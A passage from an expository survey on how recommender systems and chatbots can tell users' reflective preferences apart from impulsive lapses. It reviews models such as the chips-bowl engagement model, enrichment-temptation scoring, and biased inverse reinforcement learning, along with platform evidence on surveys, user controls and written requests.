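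Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose having real users rate a chatbot's answers again after they have had time to act on the advice. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users for ratings after conversations on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. It then checks for an email, such as a hotel confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When one arrives, BITE displays the original answer and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently.

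Eight people tested the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of the 71 conversations, and 32 of those ratings fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

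The average fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities compared, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). If none of the five had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23%. The study had no comparison group that rated answers again without a related email, so the fall might have come from the passage of time or from being asked twice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory. They tested BITE as a way to collect delayed judgments, but did not use those judgments to train a model.

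Han and colleagues caution that signals that arrive long after a response, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model than hearts. A second rating of the same answer avoids part of this problem because it is tied to that answer, but few people may bother to give one.

The questions also need to cover the lapse being studied. About 69% of the conversations BITE recorded concerned homework. A student who planned to write an essay alone, but gave in and asked a chatbot for it the night before it was due, might still rate the answer as accurate, clear and trustworthy two days later. To show whether the request was a lapse, BITE's questions would have to cover whether the student had meant to do the work without help.

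## Statistical models that estimate preferences and lapses together

A platform that collects ratings or saved items as well as clicks needs a rule for combining them when they disagree, and a statistical model can provide one. The model describes how preferences and lapses together produce what people do, and a program finds the preferences and lapses that best fit the data. Every such model has to assume something about how people fail to act on their preferences, because behavior alone doesn't show whether an action reflects a preference or a lapse.

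### The host and the bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

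Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. Four numbers determine what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
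- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. The impulsive side then keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

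value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if a visit would have negative value.

Suppose q = 0.9, W = 1 and v = 1.5. The reflective side wants 10 items, which together are worth 5 more than the alternative.

| p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
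| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | Would be −4 |

The user keeps visiting as long as p/(1 − p) is no more than 5, so the limit is p = 5/6, or about 0.833. If a platform gradually raised p, sessions would lengthen from 11 items to 15, and then the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit from visiting.

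Sessions also lengthen when the content gets better. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises to about 0.93, the reflective side wants 14 items and sessions again average 15. A visit is now worth 6, which is more than before the content improved, whereas the user in the previous case gains nothing.

A stronger pull isn't always bad for the user either, because more gripping items may also be better. If v = 1.5 + p in the example, the value of a visit rises until p reaches about 0.68 and then falls. Sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.93, when the user quits.

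The model's most doubtful assumption is that people open an app only after the reflective side has decided a visit is worthwhile. Many visits probably begin without any such decision, since One Sec's users often backed out when they had to wait a few seconds. A platform could then raise p well past the limit without losing the user. The model also leaves out habit, which Allcott and colleagues found important. Kleinberg and colleagues derive their results mathematically and do not fit the model to any platform's log.

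### What a few survey answers add

Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out what kind of content a platform has. If people choose the content mostly because they value it, as with salad, rather than on impulse, as with chips, the platform can keep relying on its click log.

A platform can ask a sample of users how much they had wanted to watch. In the example with p = 0.8, users want 10 items on average and the log shows 14. Setting the difference of 4 equal to p/(1 − p) recovers p = 0.8. The platform shouldn't simply minimize the extra items, because people who never visit have none.

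Post-session satisfaction surveys can mislead a platform that only compares long sessions with short ones. With p = 0.8, the formulas give an average value of −0.3 for sessions of 10 items and 4.4 for sessions of 30. The longest sessions look best because they mostly happen when the reflective side wanted to watch a lot, but raising p any further would make the average visit worse. The platform would learn more by comparing versions of its feed to see whether the version with longer sessions also has less satisfied users.

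The number of people who still visit is informative too. Suppose half of the users have W = 1 and the other half have something better to do, with W = 1.2. At p = 0.7 both groups visit, and sessions average 12.3 items. At p = 0.8 the second group stays away, and the average across all users falls to 7 items, even though sessions among the remaining visitors average 14.

A platform can also insert a suggested break into the feed, which gives people who are watching on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If many people leave at the break, the content probably has a high p. Autoplay does the reverse, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the higher p. Both inferences assume the designer is right about how the feature affects people.

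Engagement and value can differ even when users never lapse. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who always choose the option they value most. Most users like popular items a little, and a small minority love niche ones. A platform that maximizes engagement shows only popular items, because almost everyone will pick one, so it never learns who would love the niche ones. In one of their calculations, initially showing some of both reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised the value to users by 53.4%. An analyst who blamed such a gap on poor self-control would try to fix the wrong problem.

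### Choices and ratings as two mixtures

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which item people choose rather than how long they stay. In the model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal, and both can vary by user. People choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two values, and their ratings depend on an average with different weights. The crucial assumption is that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate something.

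Suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.7 in ratings.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Clip | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The user picks the clip but gives the documentary a better rating. A platform that knew the weights and both scores could calculate the enrichment exactly:

enrichment = (0.7 × rating score − 0.3 × choice score) / 0.4

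This gives 8 for the documentary and 3 for the clip. In practice, a choice shows only which item the user picked, so the platform has to estimate the scores from many choices by many users.

The result depends entirely on which weight is larger. Suppose instead that enrichment has a weight of 0.7 in choices and 0.3 in ratings, that the documentary has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8, and that the clip has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3. The choice and rating scores are the same as in the table. This could describe someone who sensibly picks a clip to unwind but gives in to the temptation to rate serious films highly. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains even with two kinds of data. The ratings help only if the platform is right that people give more thought to ratings than to choices.

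That assumption is plausible when someone rates a film the day after watching it, but less plausible when they tap a heart or thumbs-up in the middle of a chat, since OpenAI and Meta both found that training on such reactions made their chatbots worse in other ways.

### Recommending what people will actually watch

A platform can know which items are enriching and still not know what to recommend, because people can ignore a recommendation. One of the paper's three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

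Anwar and colleagues include these alternatives in the model as outside options. Suppose the user could also scroll through another app with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 5. The platform has a nature series with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 5, for a choice score of 5.3.

| The platform shows | The user picks | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | The other app | 1 |
| Clip | Clip | 3 |
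| Nature series | Nature series | 6 |
| Nature series and clip | Clip | 3 |

The best recommendation is the series, even though the documentary is more enriching and the clip is more tempting. Adding the clip to the list makes the user worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them.

If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 4, the best recommendation is the documentary, because the user will turn it down and study. Few companies would want to recommend something for that reason. A platform would also need to know what its users do elsewhere, so Anwar and colleagues propose short surveys to find out how enriching those activities are on average, and they assume that the activities' choice scores follow a bell curve.

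In the first test, on 1,000 simulated users, the method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, including when the program had to estimate the values from past data. When the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept people away from those options.

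The second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films were recommended to people or which they picked, so the researchers treated the order in which people rated films as the order in which they watched them, and invented the lists of recommendations they had picked from. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. After fitting the model to these data, they treated its estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of film choices. Their method again produced more enrichment than recommending by ratings or clicks.

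The test used real ratings but simulated the lapses. People may rate a film years after watching it, so the order of their ratings is poor evidence of what tempted them on a given evening. The simulated users' behavior followed the model exactly, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is correct. A better test would estimate enrichment from some people's choices and ratings, then check whether those estimates predict what the same people say a week later about how they spent their time.

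### "See less often" as an anchor

A platform may have one rare action whose meaning is much clearer than a click's. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used Twitter's "See less often" button as such an action, which they call an anchor. They assumed that a user who clicked it on a tweet almost certainly didn't value the tweet, and used that assumption to estimate how much value other actions indicate.

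As a simplified example, suppose users click "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and only on tweets they don't value. If they don't value half of all tweets, they must click it on 2% of those. Now suppose they click it on 0.8% of the tweets they open and 0.2% of the tweets they retweet. If the chance of clicking the button depends only on whether they value the tweet, then 40% of the tweets they open (0.8/2) and 10% of those they retweet (0.2/2) are tweets they don't value.

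The platform doesn't know what share of all tweets users fail to value. Milli and colleagues set it at one half because the exact share doesn't affect whether a retweet is better evidence of value than a click. If the true share were a quarter, the other two figures would be 20% and 5%, and a retweet would still be better evidence.

Their full model lets the use of the button depend on other actions too, and it needs three assumptions about the button. First, clicking it must be related to value even among tweets that received the same other actions. Second, clicking it must not cause any other recorded action, which is a reasonable assumption because people usually click it last. Third, once someone has clicked it, their earlier actions must give no further information about whether they valued the tweet.

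Milli and colleagues applied the model to data from millions of users. It ranked a retweet as the best evidence of value, followed by a reply and then a click. This order is plausible, although Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on the same platform had almost no relation to people's stated values. Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its results made sense rather than by engagement, because they doubted that engagement measured value.

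The weakest step in the method is estimating how people behave toward tweets they value. The researchers compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones that Twitter's algorithm had picked, assuming the algorithm's picks were more valuable. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may pick tweets that get more clicks for reasons other than their value. The comparison therefore relies partly on the ranking that the new measure was supposed to improve on.

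The choice of button also determines which lapses the model can detect. Someone who watches clips until 2 a.m. may enjoy each one and never ask to see fewer of them. The model would then count the clips as valued, because "See less often" identifies tweets that annoy people much better than ones that tempt them.

### Return visits and response times

Platforms can record whether people come back without adding a special button. According to Anwar and colleagues, *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) treats the probability that a user returns as a sign of long-term satisfaction. The reasoning resembles the participation condition in the chips model, since people who gain nothing from visiting should eventually stop.

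The model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) connects return visits to what people watched. A user visits more often when the value of the recommended items exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. This rule alone would make visits to a good platform increase forever, so the model adds a level of interest that long use depletes. In this model, a person might come back less often because the videos were bad or because they had watched too many good ones, and the platform should respond differently in each case.

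Habit is a bigger problem for this approach, because using an app today can increase use later even if the content stays the same. A return after two weeks away is more likely to be a decision than a return after ten minutes, which may be a reflex. A model could give more weight to returns after long gaps, but it would then learn little about people who open the app every day. Return visits are also hard to attribute to single items, because someone who watched forty videos on Monday and came back on Thursday could have been returning for any of them. Platforms more often use retention to compare whole versions of a product in experiments.

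The time people take to choose gives information about each choice. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold. The threshold c is higher for more cautious people, and evidence builds up faster when the difference in appeal, d, is larger. With the noise scaled to 1,

chance of choosing the more appealing option = 1/(1 + e^(−2cd))

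average time = (c/d) × tanh(cd)

Suppose two people both choose the clip over the documentary 88% of the time. For both of them, caution (c) times the pull toward the clip (d) equals 1, so their choices alone don't show who finds the clip more appealing. If one person takes 0.76 seconds on average, that person's c and d are both 1. If the other takes 3.05 seconds, c is 2 and d is 0.5. The faster person is less cautious and feels twice as strong a pull toward the clip.

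In this model, a quick choice is evidence of a strong preference. But Agan and colleagues expected quick choices to be more automatic and therefore a worse guide to what people prefer. The two views are compatible if d measures appeal at the moment of choosing, including temptation. Response times can then show how strong the appeal was, but the platform needs other evidence to tell whether the person approves of it.

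### Adding biases to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have to assume that people are rational. Researchers can model a person as a planner with specific weaknesses and estimate those weaknesses along with the person's goals.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) estimates preferences and lapses together for imaginary people looking for lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. She prefers the cafe from a distance but doesn't foresee how tempting the donuts will be up close. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates how likely the observed route would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, present bias, foresight and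 random error. It then shifts probability toward the combinations that explain the route best.

In one test, a person went out three times, ending up at the donut shop twice and taking the long way to the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. When the model left out present bias, it inferred that the person preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as a random error.

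The researchers also asked 50 people which place the person preferred, and 54% said the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Because the person was imaginary, the test could show only whether the program reasoned like human judges, not whether it was right.

Two other experiments in the paper show that these judgments depend on background information. Some participants had already seen Alice go to the cafe and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation for her route. Participants without this background more often suggested that she didn't know about a closer donut shop or liked the second one better. A platform may likewise need someone's earlier choices, and some idea of what they knew, before it can call a choice a lapse.

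Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models the conflict between a person's impulsive and reflective sides as a cost of self-control. Suppose a dieter can have a donut or a kale smoothie. The impulsive side values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while the reflective side values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. Choosing the smoothie denies the impulsive side a reward of 1, and each unit denied has a cost of ψ. If ψ is 2.5, the smoothie is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 right now, which is less than the donut's −1.

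When the dieter orders for tomorrow, the impulsive side discounts the future more than the reflective side does. If the reflective side gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 and the impulsive side gives it 0.6, the smoothie is worth 0.9 − 2.5 × 0.6 = −0.6 and the donut −0.9. The dieter therefore eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

An assistant that assumed the dieter was rational and saw only today's choice would conclude that the dieter wanted donuts, and might start having them delivered. Peysakhovich shows that such inferences can lead to "help" that leaves people worse off, and adapts the method to estimate both sides' rewards. Peysakhovich acknowledges that we can judge whether an intervention helps only by assuming that the reflective side's rewards are the true ones.

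### When the model of the bias is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, to study how much the choice of bias matters. A program estimated the simulated people's goals from their behavior. The researchers used simulations because nobody knows a real person's goals well enough to check the estimates. Asking people about their goals wouldn't solve this, since their answers might be biased too.

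When the program knew the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one simulation, a driver needed to merge into traffic. Far-sighted drivers behaved much the same however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a great deal about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while other short-sighted drivers merged, so the mistake revealed their preference. Out of four possible sets of preferences, the program gave the correct one a typical probability of about 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when they planned seven.

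Lapses on a video app could be informative in the same way. A user who always sticks to a plan to watch documentaries shows only that they prefer documentaries to clips. A user who resists dull clips but gives in to very funny ones also shows roughly how strong that preference is. To use this, the platform would have to know which choices were lapses and how temptation works for that user.

When the program wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from random errors, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still often gave much better estimates than assuming random errors.

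A user watched documentaries on 30% of evenings but meant to watch them on 70%. The platform can correct the 30% figure in several ways.

| Assumption about lapses | Estimated share of evenings meant for documentaries |
|---|---|
| No lapses | 30% |
| Random slips on one evening in five, in either direction | 17% |
| Clips replace 40% of planned documentaries | 50% |
| Clips replace 57% of planned documentaries (correct) | 70% |

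Correcting for random slips makes the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. Random slips always pull the recorded shares toward an even split, so the correction moves the estimate away from an even split, which is the wrong direction here. A guess of 50% made without seeing the log would be closer. Under the third assumption, the estimate of how often the user gives in to temptation is too low, but the correction goes in the right direction and removes half of the error.

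All four assumptions fit the log equally well. It would help the platform choose between them if the user said in advance, on a few evenings, what they meant to watch. Those evenings would show the direction of the lapses, even if the exact frequency remained uncertain.

### A language model that looks for motives

In these models, a researcher chooses the possible biases in advance. A language model can suggest explanations that nobody listed. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to infer people's motives from screenshots of their computers taken over at least four days.

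The system first turns the screenshots into plain descriptions of what the person did. A language model then groups descriptions that conflict or form a recurring pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. One description can belong to several groups. The model repeats the process on the motives from different days to find those that last. For one participant, it connected checking Instagram likes, programming contest rankings and other people's salaries, and inferred that he often judged himself by external measures.

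Nine participants rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3, giving 174 ratings in total. Half of the statements came from this system and half from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and habits.

| | Inferred motives | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals something important about me | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference. People also tend to accept general personality descriptions as true of themselves. Showing participants some statements about other people would reveal how much of their agreement came from this tendency.

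Zhao and colleagues tested with 12 other participants whether the inferred motives could guide an AI assistant. For a student writing a report, an ordinary assistant might offer an outline. If the assistant had inferred that the student switched between apps when unsure what to do, it might instead offer to divide the work into small steps with breaks. Participants rated the suggestions based on motives as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and equally useful for the immediate task. They were rating proposed actions, so the results don't show that the suggestions would have changed what anyone did.

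Some of the inferences were wrong in ways that matter for identifying lapses. The system inferred that one participant's time cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and treated this as a problem. "I was like, do I have a problem?" he told the researchers. He agreed that the two activities competed for his time but not that this was bad. For another participant, the system attributed browsing social media and booking personal appointments to pressure at work, although she did these things without thinking.

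The system instructs the language model to look for behaviors in tension with each other, which may encourage this kind of error. Almost everyone has activities that compete for time, and that alone is not a sign of a lapse. Also, if the language model learned its standards for a well-spent evening from text in which work usually comes before leisure, it may apply them to people who disagree.

Another participant said that several statements about her were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. A few more weeks of screenshots might have corrected those. They probably wouldn't have corrected the judgment about the other participant's cooking, because the system had already correctly identified that he cooked with friends but was wrong about whether he wanted to do less of it.

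## Platform trials of surveys, controls and written requests as ranking signals

The man who cooked with his friends could have corrected the system in one sentence if he had been asked. Large platforms do ask for users' input through surveys, settings and, more recently, text boxes. But most still rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, with good reason, because people use a platform less when it stops doing so.

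### Feeds ranked by time instead of engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on published studies, leaked documents and a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, who between them represented seven large platforms. Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. These users spend much less time on the platform and return less often.

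| Test | Result of a roughly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that people given the engagement-ranked feed use the platform more, and the difference lasts. Nobody has to open Facebook, so a feed that only exploited people's weaknesses should eventually lose them, as it does in the model of the guest and the chips.

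The tests compare whole systems, though. The normal feeds also had many ranking terms that favored good content, and in the 2020 tests the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some people may have used the platforms less because of the low-quality posts, so the drop in use is weak evidence for the value of predicting clicks.

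It is also unclear whether people return to a platform because they value it or out of habit. Cunningham and colleagues describe retention as a measure of people's active choice to use a platform, counted in daily users, monthly users or sessions. "Active choice" overstates how deliberate some visits are, since the visits that One Sec's users abandoned during its pause would have counted as sessions without it.

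The loss grew over time in Facebook's 2018 test, as it would under Allcott and colleagues' model of habit. It would also have grown this way if people were gradually discovering that the feed had become worse.

Asking users whether they are better off hasn't settled the question. In ranking experiments lasting one to six months, broad measures such as well-being and political polarization typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a platform needs about

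2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

survey answers in each group. Facebook had far more than that in 2018, when it surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being from a group that had gone six months without it. Even then, a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

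### Results that reversed

Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before launching it. Cunningham and colleagues describe three cases in which the early result was the opposite of the long-term effect.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and added watch time (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above that of users without the change |
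| Facebook removed some quality terms from a random group's ranking | Higher activity on most measures after one month, with posts seen up about 0.4% | Lower activity after two years |

Based on a two-week test, YouTube would probably have kept the tabloid videos, and Facebook would probably have dropped its quality terms, most importantly the ones against clickbait and pages built to show ads.

Reversals like these can happen when a change affects each visit immediately but the number of visits gradually. Suppose that demoting clickbait shortens the average visit by 2%, but the number of visits grows by 0.5% each month because people feel less cheated. Total watch time would be down by about 1.8% after two weeks, back to its original level after about four months, and up by 4% after a year.

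Clickbait shows why the number of visits would change slowly. A misleading headline works the first time, and it takes many disappointments before people trust the app less. Their clicks were mistakes about means, because they wanted a good story and expected to get one. Watch time reveals some of these mistakes sooner than clicks do. People click before they see the video but decide how long to watch while seeing it, so a video with a misleading thumbnail gets many clicks but little watch time.

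A long test is much worse at finding lapses that bring people back to the platform. If watching short videos until one in the morning becomes someone's nightly habit, their watch time will be higher after three weeks and may still be higher after two years. Neither running the test longer nor measuring minutes instead of clicks would reveal the problem.

Three cases also can't show how often short tests mislead. The YouTube results come from the company's own accounts, and the Facebook results from a leaked document and a 2023 book. A long test that confirmed the short one is less interesting to write about, so there may be many that went unreported.

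Workshop participants had a rule of thumb for which actions best predict that users will stay. They favored long engagements over brief ones, and actions that take effort, such as writing a long comment, over easy ones. They also favored actions that show some intent, such as saving a post, following its author or registering for an event.

Turning this rule into numbers is difficult. To find the weights that maximize retention by experiment, a platform needs many large, long-running tests. If it uses past logs instead, it has to separate the effect of commenting from the fact that people who comment a lot were already more attached to the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do this.

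Weighting signals correctly for retention could still fail to recover people's intentions. For example, Epstein and colleagues found that replies are a poor guide to people's values, but replying may still bring someone back six times in a day to check for answers.

### Scores for the quality of a post

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, models trained on the raters' judgments, or fixed rules, and use them to rank posts such as spam and clickbait lower. Most large platforms give them substantial weight, and workshop participants generally believed that many of them increase retention.

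Such scores are useful because engagement and quality often conflict. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Similarly, an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were more likely than average to call the most widely seen posts "bad for the world".

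The size of the conflict between engagement and quality is hard to measure from a feed that is already ranked. If a post needs a high combined score for engagement and quality to appear, a low-quality post can appear only when its predicted engagement is high. Engagement and quality will then look negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Workshop participants still thought they had enough evidence of a real conflict, particularly for posts about politics and health.

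Some platforms also favor posts that engage people who usually disagree. In Facebook's 2020 study of comments, those that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that engaged only one side. Ranking posts this way can filter out those that succeed by provoking one group, but not a clip that keeps people of all political views up late.

Neither kind of score is much evidence of what a particular viewer intended. Someone may have planned to watch a tabloid video on the bus. Demoting that video for everyone corrects for lapses that most viewers share, but it also overrules the viewers who meant to watch it.

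### From a few survey answers to a score for every post

An item-level survey asks about one specific post or video. Facebook has asked "Is this post worth your time?", and YouTube has asked viewers to rate videos they watched. People see such questions on only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms use the answers to train a model:

1. The platform shows the question on a random sample of posts.
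2. It trains a model to predict each answer from facts about the post, the user and the user's past engagement.
3. The model predicts an answer for every candidate post, including posts nobody has rated.
4. The ranking formula adds this prediction, with its own weight, to the predicted chances of a click, a like and so on.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. One reported that its models' predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some do better.

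A correlation of 0.2 is poor for judging a single post. If predictions and answers follow a joint bell curve, the model will correctly pick the better-rated of two random posts about 56% of the time. But a feed selects a few posts from many, which makes a weak prediction more useful. Suppose a platform has 1,000 candidates and shows the ten with the highest predictions. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected answers for those ten posts are

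0.2 × 2.67 ≈ 0.53

standard deviations above the average candidate. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the survey prediction shares the formula with everything else. The user might notice a better feed, yet the platform still could not say with any confidence that last night's third video was a lapse.

Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over clicks and comments. A small fraction of users produce most clicks and comments, and organized groups can inflate them, while a survey also reaches people who never do either. But some people won't answer, and impulsive viewers may answer less often than others. If 40% of views are impulsive, and 1% of impulsive viewers answer compared with 3% of the others, impulsive views make up only 18% of the answers. A model trained on those answers would underestimate how common impulsive viewing is.

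Survey wording also matters. Several workshop participants had seen large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people answer 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube addressed this with a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of praise to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies sometimes choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to justify demoting hoaxes, but it makes the survey weaker as independent evidence of what users want.

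In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but that other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a link, but they consider item-level surveys and better quality scores the two most promising methods available.

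People answer all of these questions by judging the post, so the questions, like the "See less often" button, miss lapses people enjoyed. Someone who meant to go to bed but watched an excellent documentary instead would rate it highly. To detect that lapse, a platform would have to ask about the evening rather than the video. Some platforms come closer with one-off surveys about whole sessions.

### Settings that few people touch

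User controls let people change their own feeds, for example by muting a word, blocking an account or asking to see less of something. On most platforms, only a few percent of users ever use any control other than following. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons, which suggests that many people would have used the controls earlier if they had known where to find them.

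An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows that leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of what a person wants. When Instagram users had to turn on the option to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on, almost fifty times the share who had chosen it themselves.

The few people who use controls provide good information. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking. Ratings on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10% less common. The behavioral signal and the survey agreed, which is better evidence than either alone.

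But the people who click the X are not typical, and some users have reported posts to hurt an opponent or promote a cause. Platforms respond by limiting how much one person's reports count, or by giving each user a trust score.

### Requests in the user's own words

A mute button can't express a wish for funny posts that aren't mean. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system that accepts such requests and adds them to an ordinary ranking formula:

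score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

The weight w sets how much the request counts. The researchers had a language model score movies against invented requests, producing 220,000 examples, and trained a smaller model to imitate those scores, because having a language model judge every item against every request would be far too slow. The smaller model turns each request and each movie into a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to get the fit. The system can store the movies' numbers, so a new request needs only one quick calculation before the system can search the whole catalog.

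The researchers first tested how far such requests can move a feed. They took two people from the MovieLens data and had a language model write requests meant to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. The requests closed roughly 30 to 45% of the distance that remained after using the best genre and decade filters. This shows that written requests are a powerful control, but not that they bring people closer to what they intend, because the target was another person's engagement-based feed.

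They then recruited 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd. Each had eight minutes to look for ideal recommendations using only filters, and another eight using both filters and written requests. The order of the two sessions varied.

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Could easily express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with the recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
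| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in the share of films marked "Interested". The fall in films people had already watched is encouraging, because an engagement model easily treats what someone has finished with as what they want next. One participant began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she decided she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

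The study is a good test of whether people can say what they want and get it on the screen, but it ended before anyone had to watch the films. This matters because Quickflix customers ordered worthy films and then put off watching them. Checking a month later which of the requested films people had watched would reveal more about their intentions. Also, 19 film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

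### Why better prediction is not enough

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that written profiles of people's tastes predicted new users' preferences much better than collaborative filtering, the standard method of using behavior records to recommend what similar users chose. The profiles remained competitive as users' histories grew, and combining them with behavior records worked best. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most earlier systems based on text profiles were about as accurate as existing recommenders, and sometimes better.

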